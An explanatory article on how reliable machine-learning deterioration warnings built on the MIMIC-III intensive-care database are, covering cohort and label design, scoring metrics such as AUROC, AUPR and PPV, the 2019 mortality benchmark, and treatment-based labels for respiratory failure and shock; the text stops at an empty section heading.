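# How reliable are machine-learning warnings of deterioration in intensive care? The MIMIC-III tasks for respiratory failure, shock and death

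## Intensive care records, prediction tasks and how warnings are scored

Machine-learning warning models for intensive care use a patient's record to estimate the risk that the patient will soon suffer an event such as respiratory failure, shock or death. Researchers fit these models to the records of past patients, whose outcomes they know, and then test them on other past patients. Much of this work uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients from a single Boston hospital. The models often score well in these tests, but it is harder to tell whether a nurse or doctor could rely on their alerts, because that depends on details of the data, the task and the scoring that a headline accuracy figure leaves out.

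### What an intensive care unit records

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people who need constant monitoring, or machines and drugs to support failing organs. Bedside monitors produce data continuously, but hospitals archive only a small part of it (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Researchers mostly work from the chart, where nurses enter or confirm heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation about once an hour. Laboratory results are added when staff order tests. The record also includes drug infusions, ventilator settings, fluid balance and written notes. Staff tend to take more measurements from patients they are worried about, so the record is uneven.

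Acute respiratory failure (ARF) is a sudden inability to take up enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. In a patient breathing room air, *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* defines it as an arterial oxygen pressure below 60 mmHg or a saturation below 90%. For a patient on extra oxygen, the threshold is a ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas (PaO2/FiO2) of 300 mmHg. Carbon dioxide may rise as well. Blood gases can look normal at first because, according to the French consensus guideline *Oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure*, a struggling patient may breathe fast enough to keep oxygen up for a while. An early warning would therefore have to detect the increased effort of breathing.

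Shock is a failure of the circulation to deliver the oxygen the body needs. *A Physiologic Approach to Hemodynamic Monitoring and Optimizing Oxygen Delivery* describes four mechanisms: loss of blood or fluid, an obstruction to flow, a weak heart, and blood vessels that distribute the flow badly. *The Predictive Value of Clinical Signs to Identify Shock* puts short-term mortality at 30 to 60%, depending on the cause. Doctors traditionally diagnosed shock only when blood pressure was low (systolic below 90 mmHg or mean below 65). But some patients' tissues get too little oxygen even at a normal pressure, and in 2014 a European task force advised against requiring low pressure for the diagnosis.

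Neither ARF nor shock has an obvious starting moment in the chart, so most of the MIMIC-III tasks use a treatment to mark onset. The marker is the start of positive-pressure ventilation for ARF and the first dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, for shock.

A few hours' warning would give staff time to look for the cause and prepare. Emergency intubation, the placing of a breathing tube, is dangerous. In one large study covered by the review *Major Adverse Events Associated With Emergency Endotracheal Intubation in Adult Patients*, 45.2% of patients had a major adverse event and 3.1% had a cardiac arrest. *Preoxygenation When Standard Approaches Fail* notes that emergencies, unlike planned surgery, leave little time to stabilise the patient first. With notice, staff can give oxygen, fluids or a vasopressor beforehand, although *Pre-emptive Circulatory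 Support Before Emergency Tracheal Intubation* describes the benefit of fluids and vasopressors as uncertain.

Waiting too long may also do harm. *High-flow nasal oxygen is the reference treatment in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* describes a 2015 study of patients who needed intubation after high-flow nasal oxygen. Among those intubated after more than 48 hours, 67% died in the ICU, compared with 39% of those intubated earlier. The median waits were 126 and 10 hours, so the two groups were probably different kinds of patient.

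*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the 2026 international guideline for septic shock, which follows infection, recommends starting the vasopressor norepinephrine within the first hour of resuscitation if blood pressure stays low. The evidence on even earlier treatment is mixed. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reports that the CLOVERS trial found almost equal death rates by day 90 (14.0% with early vasopressors, 14.9% without). One smaller study found fewer deaths with early treatment and another found more. A correct warning is therefore plausibly valuable, but not certain to be.

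### MIMIC-III and eICU

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for the years 2001 to 2012. The database covers 53,423 ICU stays by 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, as well as 7,870 newborns. The median adult was 65.8 years old and spent 2.1 days in the ICU. Each hospital admission has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, and other tables hold drugs, procedures, billing codes, notes and dates of death. Of the adult admissions, 11.5% ended in death in hospital, but the rate was 4.6% for cardiac surgery recovery and 14.5% for the medical ICU. Excluding one kind of patient therefore changes how common the outcome is.

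The hospital switched its bedside record system from Philips CareVue to iMDsoft MetaVision in 2008. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) point out in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that many clinical concepts now need two extraction routines, one for each system. The difference also affects the records used to identify the outcomes. According to the release notes in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), only MetaVision patients have a table of start and stop times for procedures, including ventilation. Fluid and infusion records, which researchers use to find vasopressors, are also structured differently in the two systems. In *MIMIC-III and eICU-CRD*, Tang, Davarmanesh and colleagues (2021) kept only the 23,620 MetaVision stays because they reflect more recent practice.

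To protect privacy, the database's makers shifted every patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200. They kept intervals, weekdays and approximate seasons but removed the real year of admission. Researchers therefore cannot train a model on patients from 2003 and test it on patients from 2010. They can only separate earlier from later patients roughly, by which record system the hospital was using. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022 according to PhysioNet, the site that distributes both. It does not offer a clean test either, because it contains the same admissions as MIMIC-III for 2008 to 2012, under new patient numbers that nobody can match to the old ones.

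MIMIC-III is popular in large part because it is easy to access. A researcher completes a course on research with human subjects, signs a data use agreement and waits about a week. After that, the analysis is unrestricted. Shared code saves work, and competing teams can test their models on the same patients. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical studies from open ICU databases up to August 2022, and 905 of them used MIMIC-III. A drawback is that so many studies depend on the patients, equipment and practices of one hospital.

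The eICU database covers 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Its data come from a telehealth program that does not include the Boston hospital where the MIMIC-III data were collected, so eICU provides an independent test for MIMIC-III models. However, only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any records of drug infusions.

### The parts of a prediction task

The designer of a prediction task first picks a cohort, which is the set of ICU stays left after exclusions, and a starting point for measuring time, called time zero, which is usually ICU admission. The observation window is the part of the stay whose data the model may use, and the prediction time is when the model produces its risk score. Some tasks require a gap between the end of the observation window and the event. The horizon is the period in which an event counts, and the label is positive if the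 event occurs in that period and negative otherwise.

An invented patient, a woman with pneumonia, reaches the ICU ten hours after arriving at the hospital. Counting from ICU admission, her PaO2/FiO2 ratio falls below 300 at hour 9, staff start positive-pressure ventilation at hour 14 and norepinephrine at hour 20, and she dies in hospital on day 9. The table gives her respiratory failure label under seven sets of rules. In all seven, the observation window runs from time zero to the prediction time.

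| Time zero | Prediction time | Gap | Horizon | Event that counts | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU admission | Hour 4 | None | 12 hours | Ventilation | Positive |
| ICU admission | Hour 4 | None | 6 hours | Ventilation | Negative |
| ICU admission | Hour 4 | None | 6 hours | PaO2/FiO2 below 300 | Positive |
| ICU admission | Hour 12 | None | 6 hours | Ventilation | Positive |
| Hospital arrival | Hour 12 | None | 6 hours | Ventilation | Negative |
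| ICU admission | Hour 12 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Ventilation | Excluded: the event falls in the gap |
| ICU admission | Hour 16 | None | 6 hours | Ventilation | Excluded: already on a ventilator |

A model that gave her a high risk at hour 4 would be right under the first rule and wrong under the second. The gap matters because the last hour before ventilation often contains traces of the decision to ventilate, such as a sedative or a burst of blood tests, and a model can pick these up without predicting deterioration. The effect of exclusions is harder to see. If a task admits only stays of at least 48 hours, this woman remains in the cohort, but had she died at hour 40 she would have been excluded, even though a warning system should catch such a case.

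The number of predictions per stay also matters. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, scored MIMIC-IV patients every hour from hour 6 to hour 48 at the latest, and counted death, a first vasopressor or new invasive ventilation within 24 hours as the event. About 48% of stays had such an event at some point, but only 2.8% of the hourly predictions were positive. (This schedule allows at most 43 predictions per stay, or about 3.2 million for the paper's 74,822 stays, but the paper reports 5.7 million, so its figures are better as illustration than as evidence.) Authors often leave such choices unstated. Of ten studies of a paediatric database covered in the review *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, most did not explicitly state time zero or the gap.

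### Three kinds of model

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Raising an input by one unit multiplies the odds of the event by a fixed factor, whatever the other inputs are, unless the researcher adds terms for combinations of inputs. The inputs are usually summaries, such as the lowest blood pressure in the window. Hospitals have long used such models. APACHE IV, a standard severity score, estimates the risk of death by applying logistic regression to data from the first 24 hours. Nearly half of the prediction studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed used linear or logistic regression.

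A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no splits, such as whether lactate exceeds 4 and then whether age exceeds 70, to sort patients into groups with known shares of events. The algorithm grows every tree on a random sample of the training patients and considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split, so the trees make different errors, which partly cancel when their outputs are averaged. A forest can find thresholds and combinations that nobody specified, but it also normally works from summaries of the window, and its risk estimates may need correction before they can be read as probabilities.

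Most of the studies that follow use a recurrent neural network called a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It processes a stay step by step, usually hour by hour, and carries a list of numbers forward as a memory. At each step, it computes "gates" with values between 0 and 1 from the new measurements and its previous output. The new memory is the old memory times a forget gate, plus a candidate update times an input gate. An output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the risk estimate. The memory allows a slow fall in blood pressure to affect the risk estimate even if no single reading looks alarming. The gain over simpler methods can be small. On vital signs and laboratory values alone, Sadanandan's LSTM reached an AUROC (a ranking score, explained below) of 0.760, against 0.749 for a tree-based method and 0.717 for logistic regression.

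### How researchers score the warnings

To turn risk scores into alerts, somebody has to choose a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom it flags. Both start from the outcome, which nobody knows when the alert sounds. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, starts from the alert: it is the share of alerts that are followed by the event. With p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate,

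PPV = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p × s is the share of all patients who get a true alert, and (1 − p) × f is the share who get a false one. When the event is rare, the second term can easily be much larger than the first. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a test with 99% sensitivity at a prevalence of 2%. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%, the PPV falls from about 67% to about 34%.

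Suppose an ICU model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Its positive predictive value would be 51% at MIMIC-III's hospital mortality of 11.5%, but only 19% at a prevalence of 2.8%, as in hourly prediction. At the lower prevalence, a twenty-bed unit that scored every patient every hour would get about 47 false alerts a day, unless it silenced repeats.

Sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV can each look good in isolation, even for a poor model. A model that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity, and one that flags no one has a false-positive rate of zero. A system that raises one correct alert a month has a PPV of 100%, however many cases it misses. None of these measures accounts for when the alert came, so a flag one minute before ventilation can count as much as one six hours before.

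The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not reflect prevalence, the number of alerts or the size of the predicted risks. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two sample scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at 85% sensitivity, produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them true. The second has a lower AUROC, 0.88, and at 70% sensitivity produces six alerts, about one in three of them true.

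They conclude that AUROC is the wrong measure for warning scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reply to such criticism that there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading, since it measures ranking and was never meant to measure the consequences of errors. They also accept that no AUROC value by itself makes a model useful. The two positions differ little in practice, since a report on a warning model should include a ranking score and must give the alert burden beside it.

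Many researchers use AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. A random ranking scores about p, the event rate, so AUPR values from cohorts with different event rates are not comparable. Sadanandan's full model had an AUROC of 0.786 and an AUPR of 0.191. At a prevalence of 2.8%, that AUPR is nearly seven times the chance level. AUPR also gives a model no direct credit for raising no alarm when a patient does not deteriorate.

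McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove how the two areas are related. Take the score of each positive patient in turn as the threshold t. Let f(t) be the false-positive rate there and a(t) the share of all patients who score above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [f(t) / a(t)]

Dividing by a(t) gives extra weight to false positives at high thresholds, where few patients trigger an alert. Correcting an error near the top of the ranking therefore raises AUPR more than correcting one lower down, while AUROC rises by the same amount for both. AUPR is thus not always the better measure for rare events, despite the common belief that it is. It suits a unit that can respond to only a few alerts, but it gives too little weight to errors lower in the ranking when missed patients are the greater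 worry. McDermott and colleagues also prove that choosing models by AUPR can favour groups with more frequent events, which in MIMIC-III might mean medical patients over those recovering from heart surgery.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. Ranking measures such as AUROC and AUPR cannot detect poor calibration, since dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave them unchanged. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a model for ovarian cancer had an AUROC of 0.91 on new patients, though 23% more cancers occurred than it had predicted. They recommend plotting predicted against observed risk, because a single summary number can hide predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others. A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing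 between patients, for example by giving everyone the average risk.

### What "reliable enough for alerts" could mean

In the narrowest sense, a model is reliable if it ranks patients correctly by risk, and most studies report how well models do this. Correct ranking may be enough for a unit that only wants to decide whom to see first, but a unit that acts at a fixed level of risk also needs the predicted risks to be accurate. A warning must also come early enough for staff to do something they would not otherwise have done, and a score for the whole stay does not show whether it does.

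The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what staff do in response. A quick look at the bedside takes little time, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues think a PPV below 50% may be acceptable if that is the response. Van Calster and colleagues recommend weighing true alerts against false ones using net benefit, which is the share of patients with a true alert, minus the share with a false one multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the risk threshold. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. The model should have a higher net benefit than both alerting on everyone and alerting on no one.

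Reliability can also mean that a model performs consistently across hospitals. External validation checks this by testing the model on patients from a hospital or database it was not trained on. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models for ICU deterioration and found that only 84 included external validation. AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in the new data, and in about half of the cases it fell by more than 0.05. These tests also drew on few data sources, with 36 of the 84 studies using only MIMIC and eICU. The review compared only AUROC, so it does not show how much calibration or the number of false alarms changed.

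Benefit to patients is the hardest standard to meet, and old records cannot establish it because they only show what happened without the alerts. Testing it requires running the model on current patients and comparing outcomes with and without alerts. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that prospective evaluation of any kind was rare among models for ICU sepsis. Even an accurate and timely alert can fail to help if the nurse already knows that the patient is getting worse, or if earlier treatment makes no difference.

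## The 2019 benchmark for predicting death in hospital

Researchers who predicted death from MIMIC-III records used to pick their own patients, inputs and timing, so a higher score could come from a better model or just an easier task. In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) published code that builds the same cohort and test set for anyone with access to the database. They took inspiration from ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which the winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. By 2019, a preliminary version of the benchmark had been online for two years, and several teams had already used it.

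In the mortality task, a model uses data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay to produce one risk score for death before hospital discharge. The benchmark has three other tasks: predicting every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours (which the paper calls decompensation), forecasting the remaining length of stay, and identifying which of 25 conditions the patient had.

### The cohort and the 48-hour rule

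Harutyunyan and colleagues started from more than 60,000 ICU stays. They dropped patients under 18, as well as hospital admissions with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, where it is unclear which stay a death belongs to. This left 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. For the mortality task, they also removed stays that lasted less than 48 hours or had an unknown length, and stays with no observations in the first 48 hours. Of the remaining 21,139 stays, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. They split the training and test data by patient, so no patient appears in both. The test set has 3,236 stays and 374 deaths.

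The last round of exclusions, mainly the 48-hour rule, thus halved the cohort and removed many deaths. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, rebuilt the cohort without the 48-hour rule and found that 10.5% of 45,493 stays ended in death. At that rate, the 42,276 stays would include about 4,460 deaths, and the mortality task would be missing around 1,660 of them, more than a third. This estimate is rough because the rebuilt cohort is somewhat larger than the original.

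A model's score on this task therefore does not measure how well it predicts outcomes for patients who die, or recover and leave the ICU, in the first two days. It is also unclear whether excluding these patients raises or lowers the score. Some early deaths and many quick recoveries are easy to foresee, so the remaining patients could well be harder to rank than the full set.

The rule also fixes the prediction at hour 48, when staff have treated the patient for two days and made many of the decisions that a warning could have influenced. Any later death in hospital counts as positive, whether it happens at hour 49 or on day 40. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the AUROC of one of their best models fell as the length of stay increased, so patients whose ICU stay ended soon after the prediction raise the overall figure. None of the exclusions removes patients with treatment limits such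 as do-not-resuscitate orders, so the deaths include some that staff had already accepted.

Johnson and Mark, in *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, instead took data from a random moment in each patient's stay, so that their model might be usable at any point in a future stay. Their gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, had an AUROC of 0.920. That is higher than any score on the 48-hour task in the 2019 paper, but the two studies differed in patients and timing, so the higher score does not show that the model is better.

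### From the chart to 76 numbers an hour

The benchmark uses 17 clinical variables:

- systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, heart rate and capillary refill (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin);
- breathing rate, oxygen saturation and the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas;
- the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, as a total and as separate eye, verbal and motor scores;
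- temperature, glucose, blood pH, height and weight.

The list omits age, diagnoses and drugs. It also omits lactate, creatinine and urine output, which doctors use to judge circulation and kidney function. Although the list is short, its data needed a lot of cleaning. Weight, for example, appears in the chart under eight different codes and in kilograms, pounds and ounces.

The LSTMs need a value for every variable at every hour. If a variable has several measurements in an hour, the code keeps the last one. If it has none, the code carries the most recent value forward, or, if there is no earlier value, fills in a preset "normal" one, such as a heart rate of 86, a systolic pressure of 118 or a pH of 7.4. A second number, called a mask, shows whether each value was measured or filled in. Suppose the invented patient with pneumonia has her only blood gas test of the day in hour 9, and her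 pH is 7.25. The model receives a pH of 7.4 for the first eight hours and 7.25 from then on, and only the mask shows that staff measured it once.

Each hour of data has 76 numbers, made up of 17 masks, 12 continuous values and 47 columns that encode the categories of the other five variables. Without the masks, a patient whose pH nobody checked would look the same as one with a healthy pH. But the masks also let a model learn from how closely staff are watching a patient, so it can raise its risk score partly because a nurse or doctor is already concerned. This could raise its AUROC but make its alerts less useful. Later researchers used artificial patients to test whether such models respond to the physiology itself.

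For logistic regression, the code instead summarizes each variable by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements. It computes these six statistics over seven stretches of the window: all of it, and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. With 17 variables, that makes 17 × 6 × 7 = 714 features. Where a stretch has no measurement, the code fills in the average from the training patients. These features make logistic regression a fairly strong baseline, since they capture trends as well as extremes.

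### How much deep learning added

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared logistic regression with six versions of the LSTM. The standard version reads all 76 numbers together. The channel-wise version runs a separate small LSTM over each variable, forwards and backwards in time, then feeds the results to another LSTM. With deep supervision, the model predicts the outcome at every hour during training instead of only at hour 48. The multitask versions train on all four benchmark tasks at once.

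The intervals come from scoring every model on 10,000 random resamples of the test set. The last column of the table gives the share of resamples on which a model had a higher AUROC than logistic regression. The paper called a difference significant if this share was above 95%.

| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPR (95% interval) | Beat logistic regression in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.848 (0.828–0.868) | 0.474 (0.419–0.529) | – |
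| Standard LSTM | 0.855 (0.835–0.873) | 0.485 (0.431–0.537) | 84.2% |
| Standard LSTM, deep supervision | 0.856 (0.836–0.875) | 0.493 (0.438–0.549) | 87.1% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 0.862 (0.844–0.881) | 0.515 (0.464–0.568) | 98.1% |
| Channel-wise LSTM, deep supervision | 0.854 (0.834–0.873) | 0.502 (0.447–0.554) | 81.9% |
| Multitask standard LSTM | 0.861 (0.842–0.878) | 0.493 (0.439–0.548) | 95.9% |
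| Multitask channel-wise LSTM | 0.870 (0.852–0.887) | 0.533 (0.480–0.584) | 100.0% |

The best LSTM beat logistic regression by 0.022 in AUROC and 0.059 in AUPR. The AUROC gain means that, in every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it ordered about 22 more pairs correctly. The standard LSTM gained 0.007, or only seven more pairs. All seven models scored far above the AUPR expected by chance, about 0.116 in this test set.

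The paper states that LSTMs beat linear models "by substantial margins" on every task. For mortality this is too strong, because three of the six LSTMs did not differ significantly from logistic regression. The paper attributes the lack of significant differences to the small test set, and predicts that linear models would improve with more work on the features. Part of the best model's lead comes from extra training labels, such as diagnoses and remaining length of stay, which logistic regression did not have.

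All of these models did better than the traditional severity scores. The best of those scores, SAPS-II, had an AUROC of 0.777. But the severity scores use only data from the first 24 hours, so the comparison favours the newer models.

The models differed more clearly in calibration, which the paper plots without giving a summary measure. The LSTMs' predicted risks were reasonably close to the observed death rates, but logistic regression consistently predicted too many deaths. A simple correction using held-out patients can easily fix this while leaving the order of the predicted risks more or less unchanged.

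### The hourly decompensation task

The decompensation task is closer to what an alert system would do. The model estimates every hour, from the fourth hour of the stay until death or discharge, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The 48-hour rule does not apply, so the task includes short stays. It has about 3.4 million predictions, and 2.06% of them are positive.

Here the LSTMs had a clearer advantage. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPR of 0.214, while the best model, a channel-wise LSTM with deep supervision, had an AUROC of 0.911 (0.908–0.913) and an AUPR of 0.344 (0.334–0.354). These figures pool the hourly predictions from all patients. A patient who stays for 20 days contributes nearly 480 predictions and one who dies after a day contributes about 20, so the results depend mostly on patients with long stays.

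Harutyunyan and colleagues also plotted the model's hourly risk for 100 random test patients who died in the ICU. In many cases the risk rose days before death, which counts as a false alarm because only the last 24 hours are labelled positive. In many others it rose only in the last few hours, and in a few it was still low in the final hour. They concluded that even a model with an AUROC of 0.91 "can make trivial mistakes". Among another 100 random patients, the model rarely raised a false alarm for those who survived.

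The label also fits deterioration poorly. A patient who collapses but recovers because staff step in counts as negative, even though a warning would be useful for just such a patient. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that their definition departs from the core meaning of decompensation, but defend it as the closest one for which MIMIC-III has precise labels. Other researchers later reused the benchmark's cohort for hourly alerts about respiratory failure, shock and death.

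### Rebuilding the cohorts of earlier studies

The case for a shared benchmark rests largely on a study by Johnson and colleagues, all three of whom also helped create MIMIC-III. They looked for published models that predicted death from MIMIC data and tried to rebuild each cohort from its written description. They did not contact the original researchers, because they wanted to know whether a paper alone was enough to reproduce the cohort. After exclusions, they had 28 studies with 38 experiments, which differed in the time window, the outcome or the patients. Only three of the 28 studies had public code.

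In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest difference in patient numbers was between 10,202 in the paper and 21,969 in the rebuilt cohort. Death rates also differed. One study of deaths within a year of discharge reported a rate of 3.3%, against 29.8% in the rebuilt cohort, probably because the original team had not reported that it left out patients who died in hospital. One of the closest matches (10,696 stays against 10,066) was for a study whose cohort was fully described in a PhD thesis.

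Johnson and colleagues then trained two ordinary models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on every rebuilt cohort without tuning them. The inputs were simple: the first, last, lowest and highest vital signs in the window, the first and last laboratory results, and total urine output. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%.

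Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because in many cases the simple models made predictions for different patients than the published models did. Four of the experiments allow a fairer comparison, since they all used the same fixed set of 4,000 stays from a 2012 competition. Their published AUROCs were 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. Gradient boosting, a standard tree-based method, reached 0.846, matching or beating three of the four. Logistic regression reached 0.827, which beat one and was slightly below the other three.

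The 2017 preprint of the Harutyunyan benchmark was one of the 28 studies, with a published AUROC of 0.863. On the rebuilt version, gradient boosting reached 0.941 and logistic regression 0.929. The rebuilt cohort included stays shorter than 48 hours, for which a 48-hour window can include a dying patient's last readings. The simple models also had laboratory results that are not among the benchmark's 17 variables. The differences of 0.07 to 0.08 are therefore better read as a measure of how far the score can move when the cohort and inputs change than as evidence that simple models beat the LSTMs. They are much larger than the 0.022 that separated the best LSTM from logistic regression under fixed rules.

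### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on the task mostly adds nurses' and doctors' notes. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, 2025) followed the benchmark's rules and its predefined test set but kept only stays with notes, which reduced the test set to 2,448 stays. They trained an LSTM on the 17 variables, fine-tuned ClinicalModernBERT, a language model for medical text, on the notes from the same 48 hours, and combined the two risk scores with a logistic regression. Yang, Sun and colleagues (*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care*, 2026) built a larger neural network that still works when either the variables or the notes are missing. They too excluded stays under 48 hours.

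| Study | Input | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, logistic regression | 17 variables | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, best LSTM | 17 variables | 0.870 | 0.533 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | 17 variables | 0.855 | 0.485 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | Notes | 0.876 | 0.526 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | Both | 0.891 | 0.565 |
| Yang and colleagues | 17 variables | not given | 0.503 |
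| Yang and colleagues | Notes | 0.890 | 0.585 |

Models that use only the 17 variables show no sign of progress since 2019. The 2025 LSTM has the same AUROC and AUPR, to three decimals, as the standard LSTM of 2019, and the 2026 network has a lower AUPR than the best model of 2019. Small differences are weak evidence because the test patients are not exactly the same, but a large improvement would still be visible in the scores.

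Notes seem to help. When Bakumenko and colleagues combined both sources, they got an AUROC interval of 0.872 to 0.909, just above the interval for logistic regression in 2019. The evidence within their study is less firm, since the intervals for the LSTM (0.832–0.877), the notes model (0.856–0.895) and the combination all overlap. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model and how much from the information in the notes. Neither study tested logistic regression on the 17 variables, and Yang and colleagues took their MIMIC-III comparison scores from earlier work on other neural networks. A fair test would give a simple model the same patients and the same notes, for example as word counts.

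Notes have a further drawback for an alert system, because they can record judgements that staff have already made. In the study by Bakumenko and colleagues, the phrases that raised the predicted risk included "poor prognosis", and those that lowered it included "transfer to step-down", meaning a move to a less intensive ward. An alert based on such phrases would tell the doctor little.

Some 2026 papers report much higher scores for a task they also call in-hospital mortality prediction. In *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026), 14 existing models that combine measurements and notes had AUROCs of 0.884 to 0.917 on MIMIC-III, even with half of the outcome labels removed. But that cohort has 37,021 stays, compared with 21,139 in the benchmark, which suggests that it includes many stays shorter than 48 hours. On MIMIC-IV the same models scored 0.969 to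 0.978, but they made those predictions at discharge, and their input included the discharge summary, which staff write when the stay is over.

*LLM4EHR* (2026) uses a large language model to align hourly measurements with the sequence of medical events. It had the best overall results among the models compared for 48-hour mortality on MIMIC-IV and on the 2012 competition data. The 2019 benchmark uses a different cohort, so these results do not show whether such a model would beat logistic regression on it.

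Bakumenko and colleagues give enough detail to show what today's scores could mean at the bedside. Both of their models classed the patient as high risk in 5.1% of test stays, about 125 patients, and 67% of those patients died. An alert for this group would have a high positive predictive value for an ICU warning, but it would miss more than two thirds of the deaths, which occurred among patients whom the models classed differently or both classed as low risk.

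## The 2019 tasks for respiratory failure, shock and death

Respiratory failure and shock often come before death in intensive care, and staff can treat both, so a warning of either could be more useful than a prediction of death. *Relaxed Parameter Sharing* (Oh, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced MIMIC-III tasks for these two outcomes. It used them alongside the mortality task from the 2019 benchmark, with the same 76 hourly inputs as that benchmark. The paper's public code, *MLHC2019 Relaxed Parameter Sharing*, adds the new labels to the benchmark's files. The paper's main aim was to test a neural network that treats the early and late hours of a stay differently, and some features of the tasks suit that aim better than they would suit a warning system.

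### Treatment records as labels

Oh and colleagues date ARF from the earliest of three records: the start of invasive ventilation (through a tube in the windpipe), the start of non-invasive ventilation (usually through a mask), or a charted setting for positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP). PEEP is the pressure a ventilator keeps in the airways at the end of each breath out. According to StatPearls' *Positive End-Expiratory Pressure* (2025), it stops parts of the lung from collapsing and so improves oxygenation. A charted PEEP setting can reveal ventilation that nobody entered as a procedure. The rule excludes entries that staff marked as errors.

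In the shock task, onset is the first dose of any of five vasopressors (norepinephrine, epinephrine, dopamine, vasopressin or phenylephrine). The shock rule excludes rewritten entries, entries with the wrong units, and entries without a positive amount and duration. For death, Oh and colleagues kept the benchmark's rule, which compares the date of death with the times of hospital admission and discharge.

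These treatment-based labels have precise times, but they depend on what staff decided to do. Oh and colleagues support their ARF definition by citing a national survey that defined ARF differently. That survey, *Epidemiology and outcomes of acute respiratory failure in the United States* (Stefan, Shieh and colleagues, 2013), identified cases by diagnosis codes, and only 49.7% of its 2009 cases involved ventilation. It covers whole hospitals and includes milder cases, so the share in an ICU is probably higher. Among medical patients with ARF, 55% of those under 45 received invasive ventilation, compared with only 25% of those over 85. Stefan and colleagues connect this difference with decisions to withhold life support, which are more common for older patients. The predictions of a model trained on ventilation records therefore reflect both patients' deterioration and doctors' decisions about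 whom to ventilate.

The labels can be false negatives or false positives. A patient who struggles for breath but recovers on high-flow nasal oxygen counts as negative, and so does one whose blood pressure recovers with fluids alone. A patient who has a planned operation on day four and comes back on a ventilator counts as positive for ARF, because the rule makes no exception for surgery.

The label rules also limit which patients are included. Oh and colleagues used ventilation and vasopressor tables that exist only for MetaVision stays, and they excluded patients without labels. This presumably removed everyone recorded in the older CareVue system.

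### What "the first 48 hours" means

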